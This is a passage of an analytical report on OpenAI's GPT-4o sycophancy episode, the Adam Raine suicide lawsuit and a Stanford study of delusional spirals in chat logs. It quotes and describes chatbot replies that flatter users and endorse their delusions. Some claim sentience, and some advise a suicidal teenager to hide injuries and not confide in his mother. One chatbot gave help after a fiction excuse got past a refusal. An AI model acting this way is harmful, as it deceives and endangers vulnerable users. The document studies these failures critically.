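users, where p₁ = 0.0007 and p₂ = 0.00084 are the two rates. That gives roughly 600,000 per arm. An increase this small would still matter a great deal at full release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a rise of a fifth would mean 70,000 more people each week.

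The same small trial reliably measures whether people come back. If 60% of users return on a given day and the new version raises this to 61%, a trial with 50,000 users in each group will detect the change about 90% of the time. A company that runs such trials will therefore see most of its gains in usage and few of the rare harms that accompany them, even if it cares equally about both.

OpenAI had enough users for a larger trial. A trial with 600,000 users in each of two arms would have included about a quarter of one per cent of its weekly users. The bigger obstacle was that OpenAI was not yet looking for distress in conversations, so it had no cases to count. A classifier could count them, but if it also flagged 1% of the users who were well, the trial would need more than eight million users per arm unless people checked the flags.

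Growing dependence is a harder problem because it raises the return rate and so looks like success. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure to the Times, saying that people return when ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That must be true of most of them. But in the research that OpenAI and MIT began in autumn 2024, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used ChatGPT most. This is a correlation, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. It was still a good reason to be wary of taking a higher return rate as a sign that a new version was better for people.

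### Commercial pressure or a missing test

The episode can be read as OpenAI putting commercial metrics ahead of a safety concern. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes", and OpenAI's own explanation is similar. The company considered whether to hold back an update that had tested well because its expert testers had subjective doubts, and launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

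Some employees had warned earlier that overusing users' choices between replies as a training signal could make the model unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did not improve much in science or reasoning, but users liked them. The article also says that the approach significantly increased daily use, and one person who worked on the model called it "a 'wow' bump". This suggests that the signals were valuable to OpenAI largely because they made the product popular.

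Lambert argued instead that OpenAI made an error in training and measurement. He disagreed with many well-respected people he knew in AI, who thought the company had made the model sycophantic on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. He reasoned that a release involves something like hundreds of signals, that nearly all of them looked good for HH, and that researchers naturally trust numbers over a feeling that something is odd. He had also talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several laboratories, and reported that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

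Lambert is probably right about those researchers, but others also had a say in the launch. Turley's product team did track retention, and he was overseeing the update. If engineers reward approval and managers choose the version that people return to, they can end up with a sycophantic model without wanting one, while sincerely trying to make the product more useful.

The claim that sycophancy was poorly understood is only partly convincing. OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a model's tendency to reflect the user back, but its release process did not cover either. In 2020, OpenAI staff had examined Replika, a companion app that used the company's technology and to which some users had become deeply attached. Gretchen Krueger,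 who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". However, OpenAI may not have understood how many people would be affected, or how badly. It said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

The two accounts conflict over what the testers said. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy; according to the article, this was before the launch decision. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, or if the decision-makers heard only a milder version of it. But if the decision-makers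 saw an explicit warning about sycophancy, the launch is much harder to call a measurement error.

The dated Slack messages and the name of whoever approved the launch would probably settle this, but OpenAI has not released them. They may still become public. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

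On the present evidence, OpenAI let measures of popularity outweigh a warning about the model's behaviour. There is no good evidence that anyone who approved HH expected it to endanger people with mental illness. HH had also passed the company's safety evaluations, so OpenAI did not ignore a failed test. But the lack of a test for flattery also reflects the company's priorities, because OpenAI had spent two years learning to count returning users and still could not measure a fault that its own rules forbade.

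### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, treat problems with personality or other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, take testers' impressions more seriously, improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and might let volunteers try some models early. Georgetown Law noted that, by July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

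OpenAI made such a change with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a sycophancy score that the company used both to test the model and as a reward signal in training. On the offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These are large improvements by OpenAI's own measure, but the A/B figures come from a random sample of all replies, most of which will have been to people in no danger, so they do not measure how the model behaved several hours into a delusional conversation.

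OpenAI has largely kept its promise to communicate better. In February 2026 it announced an update to ChatGPT's tone that Altman called "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). The company has also published safety scores for monthly updates to its default model.

OpenAI has also found a partial way around the weakness of small trials. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how, before release, the company took a broad sample of recent conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the final reply. Software then labelled the new replies for violations. This allows OpenAI to estimate how often rare failures occur without exposing anyone to the new model, though the company warns that its estimates can be significantly biased. The method also replaces only one reply, so it cannot show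 how the conversation would have continued. For that, OpenAI uses simulated users whose messages change in response to the model. Nearly 200 early-access partners also gave feedback on GPT-5.5, which is similar to the early testing OpenAI had promised, but OpenAI does not say in the card whether they included ordinary ChatGPT users.

There is less evidence that OpenAI has changed its attitude to user feedback. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant thumbs-up, but a person who has become dependent on a chatbot may report being satisfied with it for months. The Journal reported that Altman told staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that he believed the company had mitigated the worst effects.

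OpenAI's most demanding promise was to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. A release in August 2026 tested this promise. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of the previous default model's replies complied with OpenAI's rules, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so the violation rate tripled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the decline in compliance was statistically significant. The company still launched the model, saying that its online experiments had found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would investigate the discrepancy.

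As in the April decision, a good result with live users outweighed a bad sign from another test. But OpenAI had improved its method by counting bad replies instead of relying on whether people liked the model. The simulations were also deliberately difficult, so they do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The online result is more reassuring if the experiment was large, but OpenAI did not publish its size. With 50,000 users in each group, OpenAI would easily have noticed a tripling of something that happens to 0.07% of users, but would probably have missed a 20% rise. The next month OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations.

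## Adam Raine: warnings recorded but not acted on

The Raine lawsuit includes a long record of what one vulnerable user wrote and what ChatGPT replied, which the disputes over GPT-4o's launch and the April 2025 update lack. The Raines' lawyers chose the extracts, and OpenAI says they need more context. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT identified a 16-year-old as suicidal and kept replying to him for weeks, and OpenAI apparently had no procedure for telling anyone who could have helped him.

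### From September 2024 to April 2025

The fullest public account of the conversations is in the *First Amended Complaint*, whose allegations OpenAI denies. According to the Raines, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and history homework, and also asked it about universities and the rules for learner drivers. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely, anxious and empty, that his grandmother and dog had recently died, and that he lived for his family. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings, but the Raines say it did not suggest a mental health professional.

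In December Adam wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming when he was anxious. ChatGPT told him that many people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". The Raines allege that from January ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources.

On 10 March 2025 Adam asked whether ChatGPT considered him suicidal. It said his thoughts amounted to suicidal ideation and, when he told it more, called this "active suicidal ideation". Around 21 March it resisted one of his requests and gave him crisis resources. Shortly after ChatGPT suggested that he might be asking for a piece of writing, Adam replied that he was "building a character", and ChatGPT then supplied what he had asked for.

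The complaint describes the last three weeks as follows:

- **22 March:** Adam told ChatGPT that he had attempted suicide and that nobody else knew of his attempts. It thanked him for trusting it.
- **24 March:** He reported a second attempt and sent a photograph of an injury. ChatGPT advised him on making it less noticeable. He later wrote that he had tried to let his mother see it and that she had said nothing. "You're not invisible to me," ChatGPT replied.
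- **27 March:** He reported a third attempt. ChatGPT warned him of the danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later it told him it was "wise" not to open up to his mother about this kind of pain. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would stop him, and it asked him not to.
- **4 April:** He sent photographs of new injuries. ChatGPT gave first-aid advice, but when he played the injuries down it moved on to his depression.
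- **6 April:** ChatGPT discussed his plans for his death with him and, the Raines say, treated them as if they were literature.
- **10 April:** He wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11 and did not want his parents to blame themselves. ChatGPT told him that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. (Elsewhere the complaint dates this exchange to five days before his death.)
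- **11 April:** Before dawn he sent a photograph of his preparations and asked a question about them. ChatGPT answered it, said it knew what he was asking and invited him to keep talking. He died within hours.

### What the classifiers flagged

The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation software gave every message and image a probability score for self-harm. By their count, it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

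According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT did refuse when he asked for a picture of a famous person. The classifiers could block individual replies, with stronger protection for minors. But when OpenAI described its safeguards in August 2025, it did not mention treating a user differently after repeated flags on their account. It also admitted that some replies it should have blocked had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious they were.

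It is unclear whether OpenAI recorded these scores while Adam was alive. The complaint says it did, but does not explain how the plaintiffs got the scores. His parents found the conversations by searching his devices, which would be enough to count words but would not normally reveal OpenAI's internal scores. The complaint attributes at least one score to the Moderation API, a tool OpenAI also offers to outside developers. If the lawyers ran the messages through that tool later, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, not what it had on file in March 2025.

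The 0% self-harm score for the photograph Adam sent on his last night also complicates the Raines' claim that OpenAI had every capability it needed. A system that judged each image separately would have missed the most urgent warning, because its meaning was obvious only from the earlier conversations.

The lawyers' other figures are hard to reconcile with the number of flagged messages. *News Alert* (2025), a summary by the Raines' lawyers, puts Adam's use in April at 300 chats a day, 17% of them containing self-harm language. That would be about 350 such chats a week, many times the "over 20" flagged messages in the complaint. Either the lawyers counted much milder language, or the classifier missed most of what they counted.

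The 23 flags above 90% should have been enough to justify a closer look. If the classifier wrongly gave one harmless message in 10,000 a score that high, someone who sent 10,000 harmless messages would set it off about once. Independent errors would almost never produce 23 such flags. But the errors are not independent, because a novelist writing about suicide could trigger the same one every evening. A trained person reading a few of the messages could usually tell the novelist from a boy describing his own attempts.

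### The written rules on self-harm

The documents support only part of the Raines' argument that OpenAI twice removed protections for suicidal users before Adam died, first in May 2024 and again in February 2025.

OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines, as reproduced in the complaint, list content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm as "inappropriate content", which calls for a refusal such as "I can't answer that". The Raines read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but someone who writes that he wants to die is not necessarily asking for such content. The guidelines seem to be addressed to the people who wrote training examples, since they include the instruction to "still take on a task". They would have influenced ChatGPT through its training, which is less direct than the "hard stops" the Raines describe.

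OpenAI may have given up flat refusals more than a year before it released GPT-4o. In its August 2025 statement, it said that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to "shift into supportive, empathic language". This is the company's own account, published on the day the Raines sued.

In its first Model Spec, published on 8 May 2024, OpenAI instructed the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. Under the Spec, the assistant also "should not change or quit the conversation". The Spec still restricted information about self-harm under a rule on "information hazards". *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, discusses this rule.

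The Raines say that this text "reprogrammed" ChatGPT five days before GPT-4o's launch. However, OpenAI's *LLM Specification*, in a reposted copy, says the company had not yet used the Spec in its current form, although parts of it came from existing training documents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* also says the company intended the Spec as guidance for researchers and AI trainers. The sentence about not quitting may therefore be older than the Spec or have had no effect on the first GPT-4o.

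In the revision of 12 February 2025, "should not" became "should never". The Raines are right that self-harm was missing from the new list of disallowed content and came under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". But some rules under that heading were strict, including a ban on helping someone build a bomb. Under the self-harm rule in the text that OpenAI (2025) published, the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the accompanying example, the model refuses to give a method, offers a helpline and offers to keep listening. *News Alert* wrongly claims that OpenAI had "downgraded" this prohibition to taking care and trying to prevent imminent harm. The amended complaint itself quotes the prohibition.

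The example shows how to keep a suicidal person talking without enabling self-harm, which the complaint calls an "unresolvable contradiction." The February text also gives the ban on enabling self-harm "platform" authority, which users and developers cannot override, and gives the advice on mental health conversations the lower "user" authority. A more serious weakness is that the self-harm rule has no example of a user who, after a refusal, says he is writing fiction, as Adam did.

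OpenAI added rules for users under 18 in December 2025. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists self-harm and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior" among the subjects that need extra care. The second covers much of what the Raines say happened on 24 and 27 March.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. They are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection covers how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone intends. If a user had spent months discussing his own suicide and then suddenly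 claimed to be writing fiction, a model that followed this subsection would have good reason to doubt him.

The new text also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the firmest prohibitions unchanged. This suggests that OpenAI still prefers supportive conversation and has not returned to the refusals that the Raines want.

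### Engagement or clinical judgement

The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI changed its rules to increase engagement, and that this makes their case one of intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference. In the complaint, they argue that refusals shortened people's sessions and weakened their dependence on ChatGPT, but they quote no internal message or witness saying that OpenAI changed the rules for this reason. They also allege that OpenAI's own data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", meaning that they believe this without direct knowledge.

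Their main evidence is timing. Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours in March 2025, and they attribute much of the rise to the February revision. But his use could also have risen because he was getting worse, and the instruction to stay in the conversation had already been in place for nine months. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gave a different reason for the revision, which was to let people explore, debate and create without "arbitrary restrictions". Fewer refusals may also be good for business, but OpenAI's explanation does not specifically address people in crisis.

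There is also a reasonable clinical argument against flat refusals, since someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take "I can't answer that" as a rejection and tell nobody else. Under the February 2025 Spec, the model should help such a person feel heard and find further help. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had since consulted more than 170 mental health experts on recognising distress, calming conversations and guiding people towards professional care. The consultation supports the general approach, but it does not show that clinicians had any part in the 2024 wording.

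The complaint cites an open letter of September 2025 in which a group of clinicians recommended that the chatbot immediately tell anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts that it is not human and cannot give the support they need. It would then direct them to someone they trust or to 988, the US crisis line. OpenAI's February 2025 Spec includes a similar reply as an example of a violation, in which the model says it is not a therapist and passes on a helpline.

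The case for keeping a distressed user in conversation is also weaker for a chatbot than for a counsellor, who can judge the danger and send help. ChatGPT could not send anyone to Adam. If its safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, an instruction never to end the conversation will tend to keep the most distressed users talking until the model is at its least reliable. This is the strongest version of the Raines' argument about the rules, and it does not depend on OpenAI having a bad motive.

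On present evidence, a sincere clinical aim explains the written rules at least as well as a wish to increase engagement does. Commercial incentives are more likely to have affected Adam's conversations through GPT-4o's training on users' approval, which could have rewarded replies that agreed with the user, whatever the rules said.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death "a tragedy" and said his full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. It has filed the complete transcripts under seal and says the Raines' extracts "require more context", according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. The public therefore cannot check either side's reading against the full transcripts.

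OpenAI first disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company points to his earlier suicidal thoughts and to his telling ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored. The Raines' own extracts confirm that his suicidal thoughts were not new. This history makes causation harder to prove, but it also means that he was the kind of user OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to protect, and he had told the chatbot about it.

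OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to sources of help more than 100 times. The Raines accept that it sometimes did, but they call the referrals perfunctory. If the true number is close to 100, ChatGPT made about one referral for every 13 times it mentioned suicide, though a single reply may mention it several times. The timing of the referrals matters more than the total, because a hundred suggestions to talk to someone he trusted would be worth much less if, on the day he thought of telling his mother, ChatGPT advised him against it.

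In its defence, OpenAI relies on terms of use that require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit queries about self-harm, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. It also argues that Adam broke its terms by getting around its safety measures, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Its other defences include misuse, comparative fault (that others, including Adam, share the blame) and Section 230, a US law that shields online services from many claims over content supplied by others.

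The terms may help OpenAI in court, but they are a poor answer to the criticism of its safeguards. OpenAI had written detailed instructions for how ChatGPT should reply to suicidal people, so it expected them to use the product. The Raines say ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored Adam's age. As for getting around the safety measures, the complaint's extracts show Adam giving a one-line excuse that ChatGPT itself had suggested. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. He added that the company had no explanation for Adam's last hours.

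OpenAI had conceded more in August, on the day the lawsuit was filed, when it said that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said it was working to make its safeguards hold up in long conversations and across separate ones. OpenAI did not mention Adam in the statement or say when it discovered the problem.

The Raines cite this admission as proof that OpenAI had hidden a defect, but they also call it a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule. These two uses are in tension. To support the second, they say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If so, the length of the conversation cannot be the whole explanation. The sealed transcripts could settle this by showing whether the referrals became rarer as each conversation went on.

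### Where the protection failed

If the extracts are accurate, ChatGPT's replies broke OpenAI's rules at the time. Under the February 2025 Spec, the model was supposed to convey that other people cared and could help, and not to normalise harmful behaviour. On 27 March it instead steered Adam away from his mother and asked him not to leave a sign that might have led someone to stop him. OpenAI is right that context can change the meaning of a quotation, but it is hard to imagine a context that would make this advice acceptable. The Raines argue that such replies followed the Spec's formula of acknowledging feelings, reassuring the user and continuing to talk, but it is more likely that training had not made the model follow the rules reliably.

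There is also good evidence, independent of the disputed classifier scores, that ChatGPT's detection of risk was not linked to action. On 10 March, ChatGPT described Adam as having active suicidal ideation. Eleven days later, he got past a refusal just by claiming to be writing fiction. A simple safeguard would have been to make the model stricter for the rest of his time on the service, so that this excuse would fail for a user who had disclosed an attempt, even if it might work for others. OpenAI has since built a similar safeguard, called safety summaries, and reported in 2026 that it improved its default model's safe-response performance by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. That was a later model, so the result does not prove that the same method would have worked on GPT-4o.

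The best evidence that conversations like Adam's were not escalated to a person comes from OpenAI. In August 2025 it said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users were planning to harm others, and could refer imminent threats to the police. It described no such review for users who might harm themselves, and said it was not referring those cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Better detection alone would not have brought anyone to Adam, because the lack of escalation was a matter of policy.

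Privacy was a serious reason not to involve the police. People may stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them, and a police visit can frighten someone in crisis. But OpenAI could have contacted a parent. An alert after the first suicide attempt Adam reported would have reached his family about 20 days before he died, when, according to the complaint, he was trying to get his mother to notice. Nobody can know whether that would have saved him. OpenAI was still only planning parental controls when his parents sued, more than four months after his death.

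No published evidence shows why OpenAI arranged human review for threats to other people before it did so for suicide. Privacy concerns, fear of false alarms and the cost of trained staff could each have contributed, but only the cost would clearly be a commercial reason.

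## Delusional spirals in the chat logs of nineteen users

The public knows Adam Raine's conversations only through extracts that lawyers chose. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al.), a Stanford-led study published in March 2026, used much fuller records. It analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking. The logs were donated by people who believed that chatbots had harmed them, or by their relatives.

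### Who took part

Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and asked for volunteers to help study whether chatbots can unintentionally cause harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had already investigated. The researchers left out eight logs in other languages, logs they could not easily process, and logs with no sign of delusion.

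This sample cannot show how common delusional spirals are. Nobody knows how many users the 19 were drawn from, and the team kept only logs that contained delusions, so every log was certain to have them. The 19 also may not be typical of people in spirals, since someone who still believes his delusion has no reason to join a support group.

Reporters had corroborated events in several of the logs. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such spirals. Many of the 19 users also gave interviews for that project, and Moore and colleagues say their accounts matched their logs.

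The heaviest user contributed 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the lightest contributed 125. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, and the median was 14. Among the chats whose model the team could identify, 81% were with GPT-4o and about 12% with GPT-5, so this is largely a study of OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI gave the researchers a gift and credits for using its models.

About half the logs involved a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. One user wrote a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a character it played. Another tried to found a church. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

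### How a model labelled the messages

The team wrote definitions for 28 codes, such as "the user endorses a delusion" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". Because it could not label 391,562 messages by hand, it used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each message from 0 to 10 on every code that applied to its speaker, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but the codes for self-harm, violence and a few others required a 9.

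To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had labelled as matches and ten at random. Three people judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Gemini agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Two raters who labelled at random, but as often as Gemini and the people did, would have agreed on 48.9%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

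κ = (0.779 − 0.489)/(1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.61 on a similar measure. Many of these judgements are hard for anyone to make consistently.

Most of Gemini's errors were false positives. People rejected 116 of its 299 positive labels, but it missed only eight of the messages that they labelled as matches. The study's percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Some codes are also much more reliable than others.

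The table below gives the main results. The first column of figures counts every user equally, as Moore and colleagues do. The second counts every message equally, using message totals from *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same 19 users.

| Code | Average across users | Share of all messages by that speaker | Sampled labels that people confirmed |
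|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 15% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 24% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 22% | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot gives the user or chat grand significance | 37.5% | 36% | 4 of 13 |

The sentience figure is among the most reliable. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. The two figures for romantic interest differ widely because a few heavy users exchanged most of the romantic messages.

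Moore and colleagues put the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at "more than 80%" in their introduction and more than 70% in their results. The 70% figure is the better one to quote because they also use it in the summary on their project's website. But it includes a lot of ordinary politeness, since the six sycophancy codes cover giving encouragement and restating what the user said, which a good counsellor also does. The study has no comparison group of healthy users, so it cannot show that chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter other users.

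### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent. The team then looked at what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages.

After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases, or about seven. A conversation could count towards more than one of these figures.

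The 9.9% figure is uncertain because the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but not all the replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only three of the ten replies that Gemini had labelled as facilitating self-harm. One of the others was a mystical passage about resurrection. The true rate could well be lower than 9.9%, but ten labels are too few to calculate a corrected rate, and labels on replies that come straight after a suicidal message may be more accurate than labels elsewhere.

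The figure for discouraging self-harm is better supported, since people confirmed seven of ten labels and rarely disagreed with each other. It means that in more than two-fifths of cases the chatbot offered neither discouragement nor a referral within three messages. Some of those users may have received a referral earlier in the conversation, but this is still a poor record for a safeguard that is supposed to work whenever someone mentions suicide.

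The paper also gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence after a violent message. The figure is 17% in the body text but a third in the introduction, the chart and the website summary. In the chart, 16.7% is the rate at which the chatbot *discouraged* violence, so the body text probably uses that number by mistake. 33.3% is the better figure, but the same warning about the labels applies, because people confirmed only three of ten of them here too.

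At least one of the violent cases is unambiguous. A user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

Only three participants sent more than four suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four violent ones. The percentages therefore describe how chatbots treated a handful of people in repeated crises. Moore and colleagues doubt that giving such users a crisis-line number is enough, and suggest that trained responders could join the chat.

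### How a spiral builds up

Moore and colleagues published only short extracts, but two lawsuits against OpenAI quote long exchanges from similar cases. The plaintiffs are Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, and Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin. OpenAI is fighting these and related lawsuits, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

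Brooks's story comes from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* on his behalf. He had no history of mental illness when he asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain pi in simple terms. It answered correctly. He then remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the following days it named his theory "chronoarithmics", reported simulations that appeared to confirm it, and told him the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments.

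Brooks kept doubting this. He asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he asked whether the two of them were stuck in a role-playing loop, it said no and cited the hours he had spent debugging code as proof that the work was real. On 19 May he told ChatGPT that his brother suspected mania. It listed reasons why this was "discovery" and not delusion, including that he kept questioning himself.

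He wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others with ChatGPT's help. When nobody answered, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable". The complaint says he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, about 14 hours a day, and asked for a reality check more than 50 times.

In a delusional spiral like this one, each reply gives the user something new to build on. An offhand remark grew into a named theory, and then into a danger that he had a duty to report. His doubts, his brother's worry and the silence of the authorities might normally have ended the spiral, but ChatGPT treated them all as further evidence for the theory.

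Brooks finally described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true at close to 0%. Gemini was a different model and had not taken part in the previous three weeks of conversation, so his experience alone does not show which of these explains the low estimate.

Mehta and colleagues tried to measure this loop in the 19 logs. They estimated how far each delusional message raised the odds of another, in four directions: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. In their model, a single message adds

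βe^(−λn)

to the log-odds of a delusional message n turns later, where β is the strength of the influence, λ is how fast it fades, and n counts only the turns of whoever is being influenced. Their average estimates give the following multipliers for the odds.

| Influence | After 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
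| User on user | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on chatbot | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon fades. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies lasts much longer. If the chatbot endorses the delusion in every reply, the combined effect on the log-odds builds up to about four times that of its latest reply alone. The equivalent figure for the user's influence on the chatbot is only about 1.3 times. Across the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences.

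This makes sense because a language model produces each reply from the earlier conversation, including its own replies. Once it has called a theory revolutionary, that judgement is part of the text it continues. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one. Stanford has since released DelusionEval, an evaluation dataset that builds on the chat-log study.

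Experiments with simulated users support part of this account. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of conversations in which the user was equally distressed but held a delusion in only one. The chatbots recognised the distress about as often in both, but were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct delusional users towards help. These failures were associated with how much of the user's premise the chatbot had already accepted, not with how warmly it responded to the user's feelings.

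The rates at which chatbots confirmed delusions also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for four open-weight models. Developers can evidently build chatbots that rarely confirm delusions, at least in conversations of 16 turns.

### Whether the chatbot caused the delusion

Mehta and colleagues' full model fitted the logs far better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This is evidence that these chatbots affected the course of users' delusions rather than merely echoing them.

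This kind of evidence shows only that the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next. If a user spends the evening discussing his theory, both sides will produce delusional messages for hours, even if the chatbot has no effect on his beliefs. The labelling may also exaggerate the link. Gemini labelled each message using the previous three as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional too. An experiment would provide much stronger evidence, but the researchers point out that deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

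Irwin's case shows how hard the question is to answer for a single person. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* on his behalf, he is on the autism spectrum and had no psychiatric history. He had used ChatGPT for work for about two years when he began discussing physics with it in April 2025. By mid-May he believed he had invented "ChronoDrive", a system for travelling faster than light, and ChatGPT told him the theory had survived every test. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored information about his recent break-up, his depression and the invention.

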